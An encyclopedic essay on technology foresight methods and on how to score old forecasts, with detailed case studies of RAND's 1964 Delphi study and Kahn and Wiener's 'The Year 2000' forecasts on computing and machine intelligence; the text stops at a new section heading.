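# Foresight exercises on AI and information technology: their methods, their record and their limits

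## What a foresight exercise is and how it can be judged

A foresight exercise is an organised attempt by a group to explore the long-term future of a field, usually to inform policy or research funding. Governments, research institutes and firms have run such exercises on computing, automation and artificial intelligence since the 1960s, mostly looking ten to fifty years ahead. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, ran the first large one, a questionnaire study, in 1964. Some later exercises produced a list of predicted dates and others a story about a possible world, so a test that suits one kind may make no sense for the other.

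### Why states and firms took it up

Modern technology forecasting began for military purposes. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) traces it to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report in which a committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán told the US Army Air Forces what the technology of the Second World War implied and which research to pursue next. RAND took on part of this work in the late 1940s. Many firms began forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s because they wanted to know what products were coming and what their competitors would be able to build.

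Civilian governments used foresight to get more economic return from public research. *Living with foresight*, in Physics World, credits Japan's government with pioneering the practice in the early 1970s and describes its rapid spread in the 1990s. Exercises usually split the economy into about fifteen sectors, each with a panel from business, government and universities. The panels looked for likely social and market trends over the next ten to twenty years, then for the science that would meet the resulting needs. Stewart (1996), in *One, two, three*, attributed Britain's decision to start its Technology Foresight programme to the country's size and growing foreign competition, and remarked that the better private companies had been doing foresight for years.

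Some states also want foresight to produce agreement. *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight* (Yuan, 2025), a set of slides from a Chinese state institute, lists among the aims of foresight a consensus that lowers resistance to new technology and priorities that reflect the will of the state. These aims make foresight harder to score later. If a ministry funds a topic because a panel ranked it highly, and the topic then arrives, the panel gets credit for predicting something its own ranking helped bring about.

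### Foresight and forecasting

A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity, with a date or a probability, that can later be found right or wrong. "Half of new cars sold in Britain in 2040 will drive themselves" is a forecast because someone can count the cars in 2041. Foresight, as governments now commonly use the term, explores several futures to guide present choices. In *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, the Government Analysis Function tells British civil servants that such work does not aim to predict the future.

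*The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) argues for foresight because forecasting models become less reliable over longer periods. These models usually project past trends forward and let the analyst vary a few assumptions, such as economic growth, but they still rely on a fixed view of how the whole system operates, even as the world changes. The toolkit depicts possible futures as a cone that widens with time from the present. A line through the middle marks the continuation of current trends, and foresight is supposed to consider the rest of the cone too.

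Organisations define "forecasting" and "foresight" differently. The National Research Council treats scenarios as a form of "forecasting", while the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* uses "foresight" only for the application of particular tools. It is more useful to look at each statement than at what the publication calls itself. One programme can produce dated forecasts and open-ended scenarios in the same volume, and the dated forecasts can still be scored even if the volume includes a general disclaimer about prediction.

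### The main methods

Delphi is a questionnaire repeated over several rounds. RAND researchers developed it to avoid a problem with committees, where a forceful member can sway the others. Experts give their judgements anonymously, preferably with reasons. After each round the organisers send them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and the experts may revise their own. The organisers stop after a set number of rounds or once the answers settle. Technology surveys typically ask the experts to date "topics", which are individual future developments such as automatic translation. The results are then a median (the middle answer) and quartiles (the two answers that enclose the middle half). Later events can show that a median date was wrong, but they cannot refute the importance ranking produced by the version of Delphi that the Government Office for Science recommends, in which twelve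 to sixteen people propose issues, vote on them and score the remaining ones out of ten.

Agreement at the end of a Delphi is also weaker evidence than it looks. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, examined how answers to a Japanese survey changed when the organisers repeated the questions. Opinions converged, especially on dates. The expected date moved two or three years later for around a fifth of topics, and the spread of answers narrowed for about half. But between rounds the experts had mainly learned what the other experts thought. Critics cited by the National Research Council add that pushing for a representative group opinion can suppress valuable information, most obviously the views of a lone dissenter.

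A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, and it need not carry a probability. Scenario planning starts with a list of forces that are both important and uncertain. In the common version, a workshop picks two that are independent of each other and treats each as an axis with opposite extremes. Participants then describe life in each of the four resulting quadrants. A British project on reaching net zero emissions used economic growth and technical progress for one axis, and social cohesion and trust in institutions for the other. The Government Office for Science calls scenarios "neither good nor bad, wrong nor right", which seems fair for a story without dates or probabilities. The set as a whole can still fail if the world ends up resembling none of the four stories. If an author adds dates and quantities to a scenario, readers can check those like any other forecast.

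Roadmapping starts from a goal. Participants list the steps they think lead to it, including uncertain ones, and set out how the steps depend on each other and who is responsible for them. The output is a timeline. For instance, a 2022 British government roadmap for self-driving vehicles showed safety research, legislation and commercial pilots side by side and scheduled a complete legal framework for 2025. A missed date means the plan has slipped, which may be due to a misjudgement of the technology or merely a crowded parliamentary calendar. Backcasting is a similar method that works backwards from the desired future to the present.

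Horizon scanning is the systematic collection of early signs of change from journals, news, blogs and interviews. The Government Office for Science suggests that each scanner write one short note a week, so that ten people produce about sixty in six weeks. A workshop then sorts the findings by likelihood and impact and selects a handful for a report. The output is mostly a list of things worth watching, so it can hardly be false, and its usual failure is to leave out something important. Checking for this requires the old list and an independent account of what later mattered.

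Trend extrapolation extends a series of past measurements by assuming that whatever drove them will continue. It gives a number for a future date, which makes it easier to prove wrong than any other method here. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate. If a quantity doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. Over a decade, it rises 32-fold if the doubling time is two years, but only about tenfold if it is three. Small errors in the rate become large errors in the level, and a forecaster cannot tell from the past series alone when the rate will change.

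The National Research Council concluded that none of these methods is enough on its own and recommended combining them. Most national exercises do, so a single report often has to be judged in more than one way.

### Capability, date and effect

A statement about future technology can concern whether a capability will arrive, when it will arrive, or what its social effects will be. For example, a panel might predict that machines will translate ordinary prose as well as a professional does, the year this will happen, or how it will affect translators' wages or trade between countries that share no language. The panel can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others.

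Forecasters can misjudge a technology's market and effects even when the technology already works. Early forecasters misjudged the markets for the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet because, according to the National Research Council, they did not imagine how falling prices and network effects (a network gains value as more people join it) would combine. Xerox had a working graphical interface with a mouse, but its management did not foresee how cheap personal computing would affect the company's document business.

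Dates also need care, because "arrival" can mean a first laboratory demonstration, a product on sale or everyday use, and these can be decades apart. In the Chinese questionnaire that Yuan describes, respondents estimate the time to industrialisation. Respondents who are asked when the same topic will become technically possible will give earlier dates. Claims about effects are usually conditional on something else happening first, such as a capability appearing, and nobody can score them if it never does.

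The largest claims about social effects concern transformative change, meaning a change in economy and society comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many correct forecasts about gadgets are weak evidence of skill in forecasting such change. It has perhaps two precedents, too few to estimate how often it happens. Experts may also disagree about which model to use or how to value the outcomes, a condition known as deep uncertainty.

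### Scoring an old exercise

A foresight exercise can be judged by its accuracy or by its usefulness to decision makers. The National Research Council thought usefulness was the better measure, so that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than would have been made without it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose scheme appears on the page of WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, distinguished *consistency* (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), *quality* (it matches what happened) and *value* (it helps somebody decide). A forecast can have high quality but little value. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It also notes that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when missing one would have serious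 consequences, as with fog at airports.

A panel that warns of an unlikely disaster may be right to do so even if the disaster never comes. But it is hard to defend foresight by its value, because nobody observes the decisions people would have made without the exercise. The Government Office for Science concedes that such impact is hard to prove after the event. An outsider can, however, check the quality of an exercise, at least where it made forecasts.

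The most common measure is the realisation rate, the share of topics in an old survey later judged to have come about, wholly or partly. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes how the institute, as contractor, judged topics from the 1990s surveys of the Japanese government's science policy institute. The contractor's staff first rated each topic, then searched open sources for evidence on those rated as realised or partly realised, sent experts a questionnaire where no objective judgement was possible, and settled the final ratings in meetings. This careful process still leaves some topics to opinion, and the evidence search seems better suited to catching false successes than successes that the first rating had missed.

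Suppose that in 2000 two panels each made ten forecasts for 2020. Panel A forecast developments such as cheaper computer memory and more households online, and nine of its forecasts came true, a hit rate of 90%. Panel B chose developments that few people then expected, and four came true in full, a hit rate of 40%. Suppose also that a well-informed outsider in 2000 would have given each of A's forecasts a 90% chance and each of B's a 10% chance. The outsider would have expected nine hits from A, so A's record shows no special insight. The outsider would have expected only one hit from B. If B's forecasts were independent, the chance of four or more coming true by luck would be only about 1.3%.

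The topics in real surveys are seldom independent. Dozens of computing topics may all depend on chips getting cheaper, so one assumption that happens to be right can produce many correct forecasts. It is also hard to recover the probabilities an outsider would have given beforehand, because anyone asked now knows how things turned out. A simple rule that needs no expertise, such as "present trends continue", is often the best available substitute.

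The score also depends on how partial successes are counted. If the judges find that three of B's remaining six forecasts came about in part, B scores 40% when only full successes count, 55% when partial successes get half credit, and 70% when they get full credit. The 70% should be compared with a baseline that also counts partial successes in full. If the outsider had given each of B's developments a 40% chance of happening *at least partly*, the expected number of hits would be four rather than one, which would make B's seven much less impressive.

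In real data, counting partly realised topics can also change which survey appears more accurate. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compared five Japanese surveys, each assessed about twenty years after it was carried out. Assessors judged 28% of the topics in the 1970 survey fully realised, 36% partly realised and 36% not realised. For the 1991 survey, the figures were 10%, 58% and 32%. The later survey does slightly better if partly realised topics are included, at 68% against 64%, but the earlier survey's rate of full realisation is nearly three times as high. Anyone quoting a realisation rate should therefore say whether it includes partly realised topics.

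A realisation rate can also hide delay. If a panel forecast a topic for 1985 and it arrived in 1997, an assessment in 2000 counts it as realised. Timing error, the actual year minus the forecast year, would record it as twelve years late. One topic ten years early and another ten years late give a mean error of zero, so it helps to average the size of the errors as well, ignoring their sign. Topics that have not yet arrived have no actual year, so neither average can include them, and both will make the panel look more punctual than it was.

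Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities forecasters state and how often the events happen. Of the events given a 70% probability, about 70% should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts with stated probabilities, which the older Delphi surveys rarely supply. The quartiles in those surveys measure how far the experts disagreed with each other, so they shouldn't be read as a range with a 50% chance of containing the true date. If every member of a panel answers "1990", the range has no width, however unsure each of them was. Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely topics from unlikely ones. A forecaster who knows that three in ten topics in a field usually come about, and who gives every topic 30%, may be perfectly calibrated.

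## The RAND Delphi study of 1964

In the early 1960s, governments were making plans for schools, cities and weapons that would last for decades, and those plans relied on guesses about the future. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) argued that since planners cannot avoid guessing, they should at least collect experts' guesses systematically. Theodore Gordon was a consultant to RAND, and Olaf Helmer worked there. They found almost no tested techniques for looking ten to fifty years ahead, so they intended the study to test the Delphi method as well as produce forecasts. It covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

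They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants, so just over half had ties to the institute that ran the study. Most respondents were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians, and only nine were social scientists. Those who agreed to be named included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming.

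Each subject had its own panel, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14.5 people per panel replied in each round. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in successive rounds. Only 15% of its members answered all four, and 42% answered just one. Its forecasts are the median answers of a small group whose membership kept changing.

### One forecast through four rounds

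In the first, open-ended questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to name inventions that the world urgently needed and that were feasible within fifty years. They sorted the replies into 49 items, including the popular use of drugs that control personality.

In the second round, respondents spread 100 percentage points over a series of future periods to show when they expected each item to happen. The organisers then worked out the year in which each person's running total reached 50%. For example, someone who put 20 points on the years before 1980 and 30 on the 1980s would have a "50% year" of about 1990. For the personality drugs, the median of these years was 2050, and the quartiles were 1984 and 2050.

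Gordon and Helmer suspected that panelists had read the item differently, so in the third round they asked instead about widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs to produce specific psychological reactions. The median fell to 2000, with quartiles of 1980 and 2033. In the fourth round they excluded alcohol and asked about specific changes in personality characteristics. They also told the panel that the majority expected this by 2000, and that a minority expected it to take fifty years or more because research had barely begun and society would resist. The median fell to 1983, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000.

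The range covering the middle half of the answers had shrunk from 66 years to 20, but not necessarily because the experts had reasoned their way to agreement, since the question had changed twice and the respondents had changed too. The science panel returned 11 questionnaires in the second round and 23 in the fourth, so at least 12 of the 23 final respondents had not taken part in the second. The final median fell just outside the middle half of the original answers. Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that the sharper wording had narrowed the range, and they were even less sure that it had moved the median.

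It is also unclear whether the forecast of 1983 was right. Millions of people took tranquillisers in the 1970s and antidepressants from the 1990s, but doctors prescribe these for illness, and the item could mean something more ambitious.

Rewording had an even larger effect on an item about machine intelligence. The automation panel first considered whether computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this item with one about a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median date for the new item was at first 1995 and then 1990, but much of the apparent agreement came from asking about something easier.

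Across all repeated questions, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. The automation panel converged least, with a typical ratio of 0.73. Panellists disagreed more about events further in the future. If the median date was *x* years away, the quartile range was about *x* years wide, running on average from 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For a median date of 2000, that means roughly 1988 to 2024.

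Some panels also gave a year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for 50% confidence, so a panel that was 50% confident of an event within 20 years would typically be 90% confident of it within 36.

Forecasts with narrow ranges could still be wrong. The space panel agreed closely about the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The study's composite picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, none of which had happened by then.

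### The computing forecasts against the world of 2026

The automation panel estimated dates for 25 developments and expected about half of them by 1979. Five of the study's forecasts matter most for later work on AI.

The science panel expected automated translators in the first half of the 1970s, and the automation panel expected a translator with correct grammar between 1974 and 1979. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective published by RAND, counts translation among the predictions that came true. Phones can now translate ordinary prose grammatically in seconds, but machines did not reliably produce fluent, grammatical translations until the neural systems of the mid-2010s, about forty years later than the automation panel expected.

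**Office work.** The panel expected the automation of offices and services to displace 25% of the then-current workforce between 1974 and 1979. Nothing like this had happened by 1979, and automation has still not put a quarter of any industrial country's workers out of work. "Displacement" could also include typists and filing clerks who found other jobs after their occupations shrank. Their share over sixty years may be large, but the panel set no rule for counting them. Bauman notes that robotics has eliminated some jobs, which is true but a much weaker claim than the forecast.

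**IQ tests.** The final median date for a machine scoring above 150 was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The machine only had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. No machine could do this across a standard test in 1990 or 2000. General-purpose AI models of 2025 and 2026 can read such questions and answer many of them, so something close to the capability arrived about 35 years after the median date. Whether a model scores above 150 is harder to check, because fewer than one person in a thousand scores that high, which leaves test makers few people to compare it with. The model may also have been trained on published test questions.

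**Man-machine symbiosis.** Two panels considered a direct link between brain and computer that would extend a person's intelligence. The science panel's median was 2020, with an upper quartile of "never". The automation panel's median was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. As of 2026, a small number of paralysed people have brain implants that restore lost abilities by letting them move a cursor or produce speech, but nobody has yet used one to become generally more intelligent. Both medians were therefore too early, though the automation panel's quartiles were six centuries apart, which suggests that the panel had little idea of the date.

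**A guaranteed minimum.** The panel estimated when high production from automation would lead to international agreements guaranteeing certain economic minimums to the world's population. The median date was 2024, and the quartiles were 2018 and 2100. No such agreement exists. Bauman points to experiments with basic income and to support payments during the COVID-19 pandemic, but these were national, and high production from automation did not pay for them.

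The panels were better at predicting which capabilities would arrive than when, and they were worst at predicting social effects. They also misjudged which tasks would be hard. They expected widespread robot services, including household robots and sewer inspectors, before newspapers delivered electronically and printed at home. Online newspapers became common in the 1990s, while household robots still do little beyond cleaning floors and mowing lawns. The panel put centralised wiretapping last on its list, no earlier than the guaranteed minimum it expected in 2024, but in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed bulk interception by American and British agencies.

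Some items are too vague to score. For example, the panel expected production lines to make computers "with motivation by education" between 1979 and 1990. The phrase has many possible meanings, though a reader today might take it as a forecast of machine learning.

The panel's population forecast was less accurate than a simple extrapolation. Its median for the year 2000 was 5.1 billion people, 65% more than in 1963. Extrapolating growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so the panel was 16% too low and the extrapolation about 5% too high. Gordon and Helmer noticed that their panel's whole quartile range lay below the extrapolated curve. They wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic about birth control and food after another round or two.

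### Unemployment and its remedies

Many Americans in 1964 feared that computers would cause mass unemployment. In March, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of academics and activists, wrote to President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between work and income, and asked for a guaranteed income. Congress set up a national commission on automation a few months later.

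Almost everyone on RAND's automation panel thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals. The majority thought that suitable counter-measures would prevent severe disruption, even if governments only took them after the trouble had begun. Panel members proposed ten measures and then rated them:

| Measure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Probability |
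|---|---|---|---|
| Create new types of employment | moderate to high | high | moderate to high |
| Retrain people whom automation has made unemployed | moderate | moderate to high | high |
| All-out vocational training | minor to moderate | moderate to high | moderate to high |
| Education for better use of leisure | minor to moderate | moderate to high | moderate to high |
| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions, including parts of the US | moderate | moderate | moderate |
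| Two compulsory years of education after high school | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Shorten the work week by 20% | minor to moderate | neutral to moderate | moderate to high |
| Massive public works | minor to moderate | neutral | moderate |
| Lower the retirement age by five years | minor to moderate | neutral | moderate |
| Protect household and service jobs from automation | nil to minor | negative | minor |

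Gordon and Helmer remarked that the three ratings were highly correlated. Governments may tend to adopt measures that are good and effective, but respondents may also have overrated the chances of measures they favoured. The ratings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The shorter work week is a partial exception, since the panel thought it fairly likely but did not much want it. However, the standard full-time week in the United States is still forty hours. Congress later raised the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, the opposite of the ninth measure.

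Gordon and Helmer went further than most of their panel. They thought an automated economy might need only the ablest people to manage it, leaving a majority "economically useless", so that earning a living would become a privilege and society would have to invent new leisure activities. One respondent disagreed, seeing no relation between levels of technology and employment, and thought technology was changing no faster than it had over the previous hundred years.

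The dissenter was closer to right for the next few years. American unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to below 4% by the end of the decade, and the national commission concluded in 1966 that weak demand explained the earlier unemployment better than technology did. This shows that a large majority of a panel, with the organisers on its side, could be wrong about the near future of a widely discussed problem, though it does not settle how more capable machines will affect employment.

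A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it. One panellist objected that some forecasts might cause or prevent the events they described, and that stating a probability for such an event would be circular. Gordon and Helmer replied with a mathematical argument. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event if somebody announces that its probability is *x*. A forecast is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*. If *f* is continuous, at least one value of *x* must satisfy *f*(*x*) = *x*, because a continuous curve that takes values between 0 and 1 has to meet the diagonal.

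Suppose upheaval has a 60% chance if nobody announces a risk, and each percentage point of announced risk prompts enough action to reduce the real risk by half a point. Then *f*(*x*) = 0.6 − 0.5*x*. Announcing 60% would reduce the risk to 30%, making the forecast wrong, while announcing 40% would reduce it to exactly 40%. So the forecast need not be circular, but the forecaster must know how people will respond to it, which is at least as hard to predict as the technology. If announcements make an event more likely, several different forecasts might each prove correct.

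### What the panels left out

Gordon and Helmer admitted that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected" and had to concentrate on developments that people could extrapolate from the present. One respondent went further, predicting that behavioural science would soon discover that nobody can forecast the future, because it depends on inventions not yet made.

Sometimes, though, someone thought of the right development and the procedure dropped it. The automation panel's second questionnaire listed personal, pocket-sized high-speed computers and a permanent telephone number for each individual. Neither is among the 25 developments with published dates. Such losses resulted from the study's design. After the second round, 39 of the science panel's 49 items showed too little agreement. Gordon and Helmer kept the 17 they thought deserved further study and dropped the other 22.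 They later conceded that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, and that they might then have kept some of the items they rejected early.

### Whether repeated rounds improve accuracy

The 1964 study made Delphi popular. Firms used it to forecast technology, and Japan's government adopted it for national surveys. RAND then tested the method on questions with known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported ten experiments from 1968 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Dalkey was not a neutral judge, since he and Helmer had introduced the feedback rounds in 1953. He compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion. The students formed 14 groups of 11 to 30 people and gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style factual questions.

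Part of Delphi's appeal is mathematical. The median of a group's answers is always at least as close to the truth as half of the answers are, since if the true value is above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far off. In Dalkey's data, the median's average error also kept falling as groups grew, up to 29 people, the largest size he plotted. This supports asking many people once, but it doesn't show that further rounds help. Doing at least as well as half the group is also of little use if nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as the automation panel did about translation.

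Dalkey found that anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. Groups whose first answers varied more had larger average errors, and members' combined ratings of their own competence were a useful indicator of a group's accuracy. He concluded that the evidence for Delphi was now much stronger.

This is decent evidence for using anonymous rounds instead of a meeting to estimate existing facts, but much weaker evidence for using them to make forecasts. Someone in a group of students may half-remember the length of a river, and feedback can move the others towards that person's answer. Nobody on the 1964 panels knew when machines would be able to translate, so feedback could not help them in the same way. Dalkey distinguished knowledge from opinion and speculation, and classed much long-range forecasting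 as opinion "and possibly worse".

Harold Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND also published, was far more hostile. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments with people. He found vague questions, no systematic way of choosing experts, and snap judgements on complex issues. He also found that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's, and he thought that Delphi's consensus often came from group suggestion. Above all, he objected that organisers seldom tied their questions to anything that could show independently whether the answers were right. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles and applications.

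Much of this fits the 1964 study. Gordon and Helmer had admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. In the drug example, they told the panel that most members expected the development by 2000, and the upper quartile was then exactly 2000. This result is consistent with suggestion, though one item cannot prove it.

Sackman's case against Delphi's results was weaker than his case against its procedures. He acknowledged that he had suggested but not proven that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. A planner who accepted all his criticisms would still need some way to estimate dates, and a badly run committee might do worse than Delphi.

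*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, defended long-term forecasting after some disenchantment with the RAND study and its successors. It proposed judging forecasts by how well they help people distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By that test, Delphi can help by exposing a badly worded question, but it can also do harm if the later rounds remove genuine disagreement.

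The IQ item looks like an example of such harm. In the third round, when the panel first estimated a date for the test score, the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. Before the fourth round, the organisers added only a clarification that the machine should be judged by its answers, and the quartiles became 1984 and 2000. Machines began to answer such tests within the wider range, but more than two decades after the narrower one ended, so anyone who took the narrowing as a sign of better knowledge would have been misled. Part of the change may have come from new respondents, since 15 people replied in the third round and 19 in the fourth.

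## Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000

Three years after the RAND study, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of speculation about the following thirty-three years. Kahn had become famous at RAND for his work on nuclear war, and in 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, which did similar research for government clients. Wiener was a sociologist on its staff. The book grew out of the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of thirty people that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences convened in 1965 under the sociologist Daniel Bell. The commission asked Kahn to compile a baseline of likely developments for it to debate.

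Kahn and Wiener described their method in *Toward the Year 2000*, the 1967 issue of *Daedalus* that published the commission's first papers. They started with thirteen long-run trends, which they collectively called the "multifold trend". These included growth in scientific knowledge, affluence, urbanisation and the capacity for mass destruction, and the spread of a secular, worldly culture. Most of the trends went back centuries, so Kahn and Wiener expected them to last at least until 2000. They then grouped major events since 1900 into blocks of thirty-three years, to see which combinations had produced something new. Finally, they extended statistical series such as population, literacy, national product and energy use.

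The result was a "surprise-free" projection, one that seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. They built a "standard world" and several "canonical variations" around this projection. They did not claim that it was likely. If there are a thousand possible futures, they wrote, the surprise-free projection may have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be more probable than each of the other 999.

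According to *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's contemporary review of the book, Kahn and Wiener expected the United States and Russia to remain the only superpowers and thought that as many as fifty countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1990s. They also projected a four-day work week and a median American family income of $21,000. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons in 2000, and the five-day week remained standard. Median family income in 2000 was a little under $10,000 in mid-1960s prices.

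### Scoring the hundred innovations

The easiest part of the book to check is a list of one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how eight experts from industry and universities had rated them. Each expert independently gave every item a score from 1 to 5:

1. a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
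2. a good prediction that had come true
3. something that might still happen
4. simply wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

About 45% of the forecasts on the list counted as accurate, meaning that their average score was 2 or lower. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) used these ratings to examine the book for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He thought the method reasonable enough that a second assessment would add little.

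The scale combines whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was, so the cut-off can produce odd results. If seven judges give an item a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the item fails, even though seven of the eight think it happened. But an item that gets a 1 from four judges and a 3 from the other four averages exactly 2 and passes. The total still seems fairly robust. The futurist Andy Hines went through the list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000, with another 25% close. His check was not independent, since he knew Albright and had just reread the study.

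The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, an inexpensive ground-based missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The judges disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener appear to have been much too confident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it a "great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considered that this could mean either that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen, or that they thought 90–95% of them each had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%. Even the second reading implies at least 58 successes (0.90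 × 0.65 × 100), well above 45.

Muehlhauser preferred the first reading because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener gave these even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 are probabilities of about 17% to 83%, so if every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, each main-list item had a probability above 83%. This argument may take casual wording too literally, since the probabilities on the two lists could have overlapped a little. But it is hard to find any reading on which Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated.

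It's much less clear whether 45% is a poor result. Muehlhauser had no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred innovations were. As a rough comparison, Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that less than half of an older set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. That suggests Kahn and Wiener had an ordinary hit rate but unusually high confidence, though Wise's forecasters were attempting different things.

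### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted the hundred items into nine fields, including aerospace, health, materials and defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. If twenty of the hundred items had been in computers and communication, for example, 16 of those would have been correct, compared with only 29 of the other eighty, or 36%.

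Albright attributed this to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing and communication, which were already visible in 1967. Falling costs also made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute to it, which helped sustain the trends. He advised forecasters to look for similar trends in other technologies.

One objection is that other fields also had impressive trends in 1967. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argued that projecting the historic pace of change would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics. Aircraft speeds, for instance, had risen for sixty years, and Bell expected supersonic transport to bring the world closer together. Concorde entered service in 1976 but carried few passengers, and airlines retired it in 2003.

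This is a good reason to distrust trends in general, but Albright's condition was stricter than Kay's. Albright required capability to rise while cost fell, and supersonic flight was always expensive. The harder problem is that Albright knew in 2002 which trends had lasted. A forecaster in 1967 would have needed a reason to expect chips to keep getting cheaper for another three decades, and the integrated circuit was then less than ten years old.

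A steady trend could also support a good forecast outside computing. At one of the commission's meetings, the oceanographer Roger Revelle extrapolated the trend in fuel burning and said that the air in 2000 would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1900. He was almost exactly right. But he could only say that temperatures might rise by a few tenths of a degree or by three or four degrees, because scientists did not understand well enough how the gas affected the climate.

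The wording of the items probably also explains part of the gap between fields. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" only needed that use to spread. Human hibernation lasting months required a biological discovery that nobody had made. The difference in hit rates therefore exaggerates how much better Kahn and Wiener understood computing than other fields.

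Forecasters can also rely too much on exponential trends. The engineer Dan Luu checked the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential growth to continue in computing and many other areas. A widely repeated claim puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, but Luu checked the predictions behind that claim and counted only 7% as correct. The difference partly reflects how strictly people grade, but Luu also identified specific mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was increasing by almost half a year every year and would soon increase by more than a year per year, when the actual rate in the United States was about 0.2 years. Luu also thought Kurzweil had relied on the shape of the curve for chips and ignored the engineers, who expected performance gains to slow for known physical reasons.

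### What the book expected of machine intelligence

None of the hundred innovations required a machine with general intelligence, so the 80% score does not measure how well Kahn and Wiener judged the prospects for such a machine. They put "true" artificial intelligence on the list of 25 less likely possibilities, which implies a probability between 17% and 83%. Elsewhere in the book they thought that computers in 2000 would probably match or surpass *some* of the most human-like intellectual abilities, perhaps including creative ones. They added that if computers proved unable to do this, it would be one of the century's most important discoveries.

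A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, which easily satisfies the weaker claim. "True" artificial intelligence did not arrive by 2000, but it is hard to judge a forecast with such a wide range of odds from a single failure.

Kahn and Wiener based their optimism partly on hardware. They measured a computer's performance by dividing its memory by the time it took to add two numbers, and observed that this ratio had grown tenfold every two or three years. Over thirty-three years, growth at this rate means an increase of between 10^11 and about 10^16. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s, the CDC 6600, could do about three million operations a second and had about one megabyte of memory. The fastest of 2000, IBM's ASCI White, could do about twelve trillion and had six terabytes. Counting all its processors together, the ratio had increased by a factor of roughly 2 × 10^13, well within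 the extrapolated range.

### How widespread the optimism was

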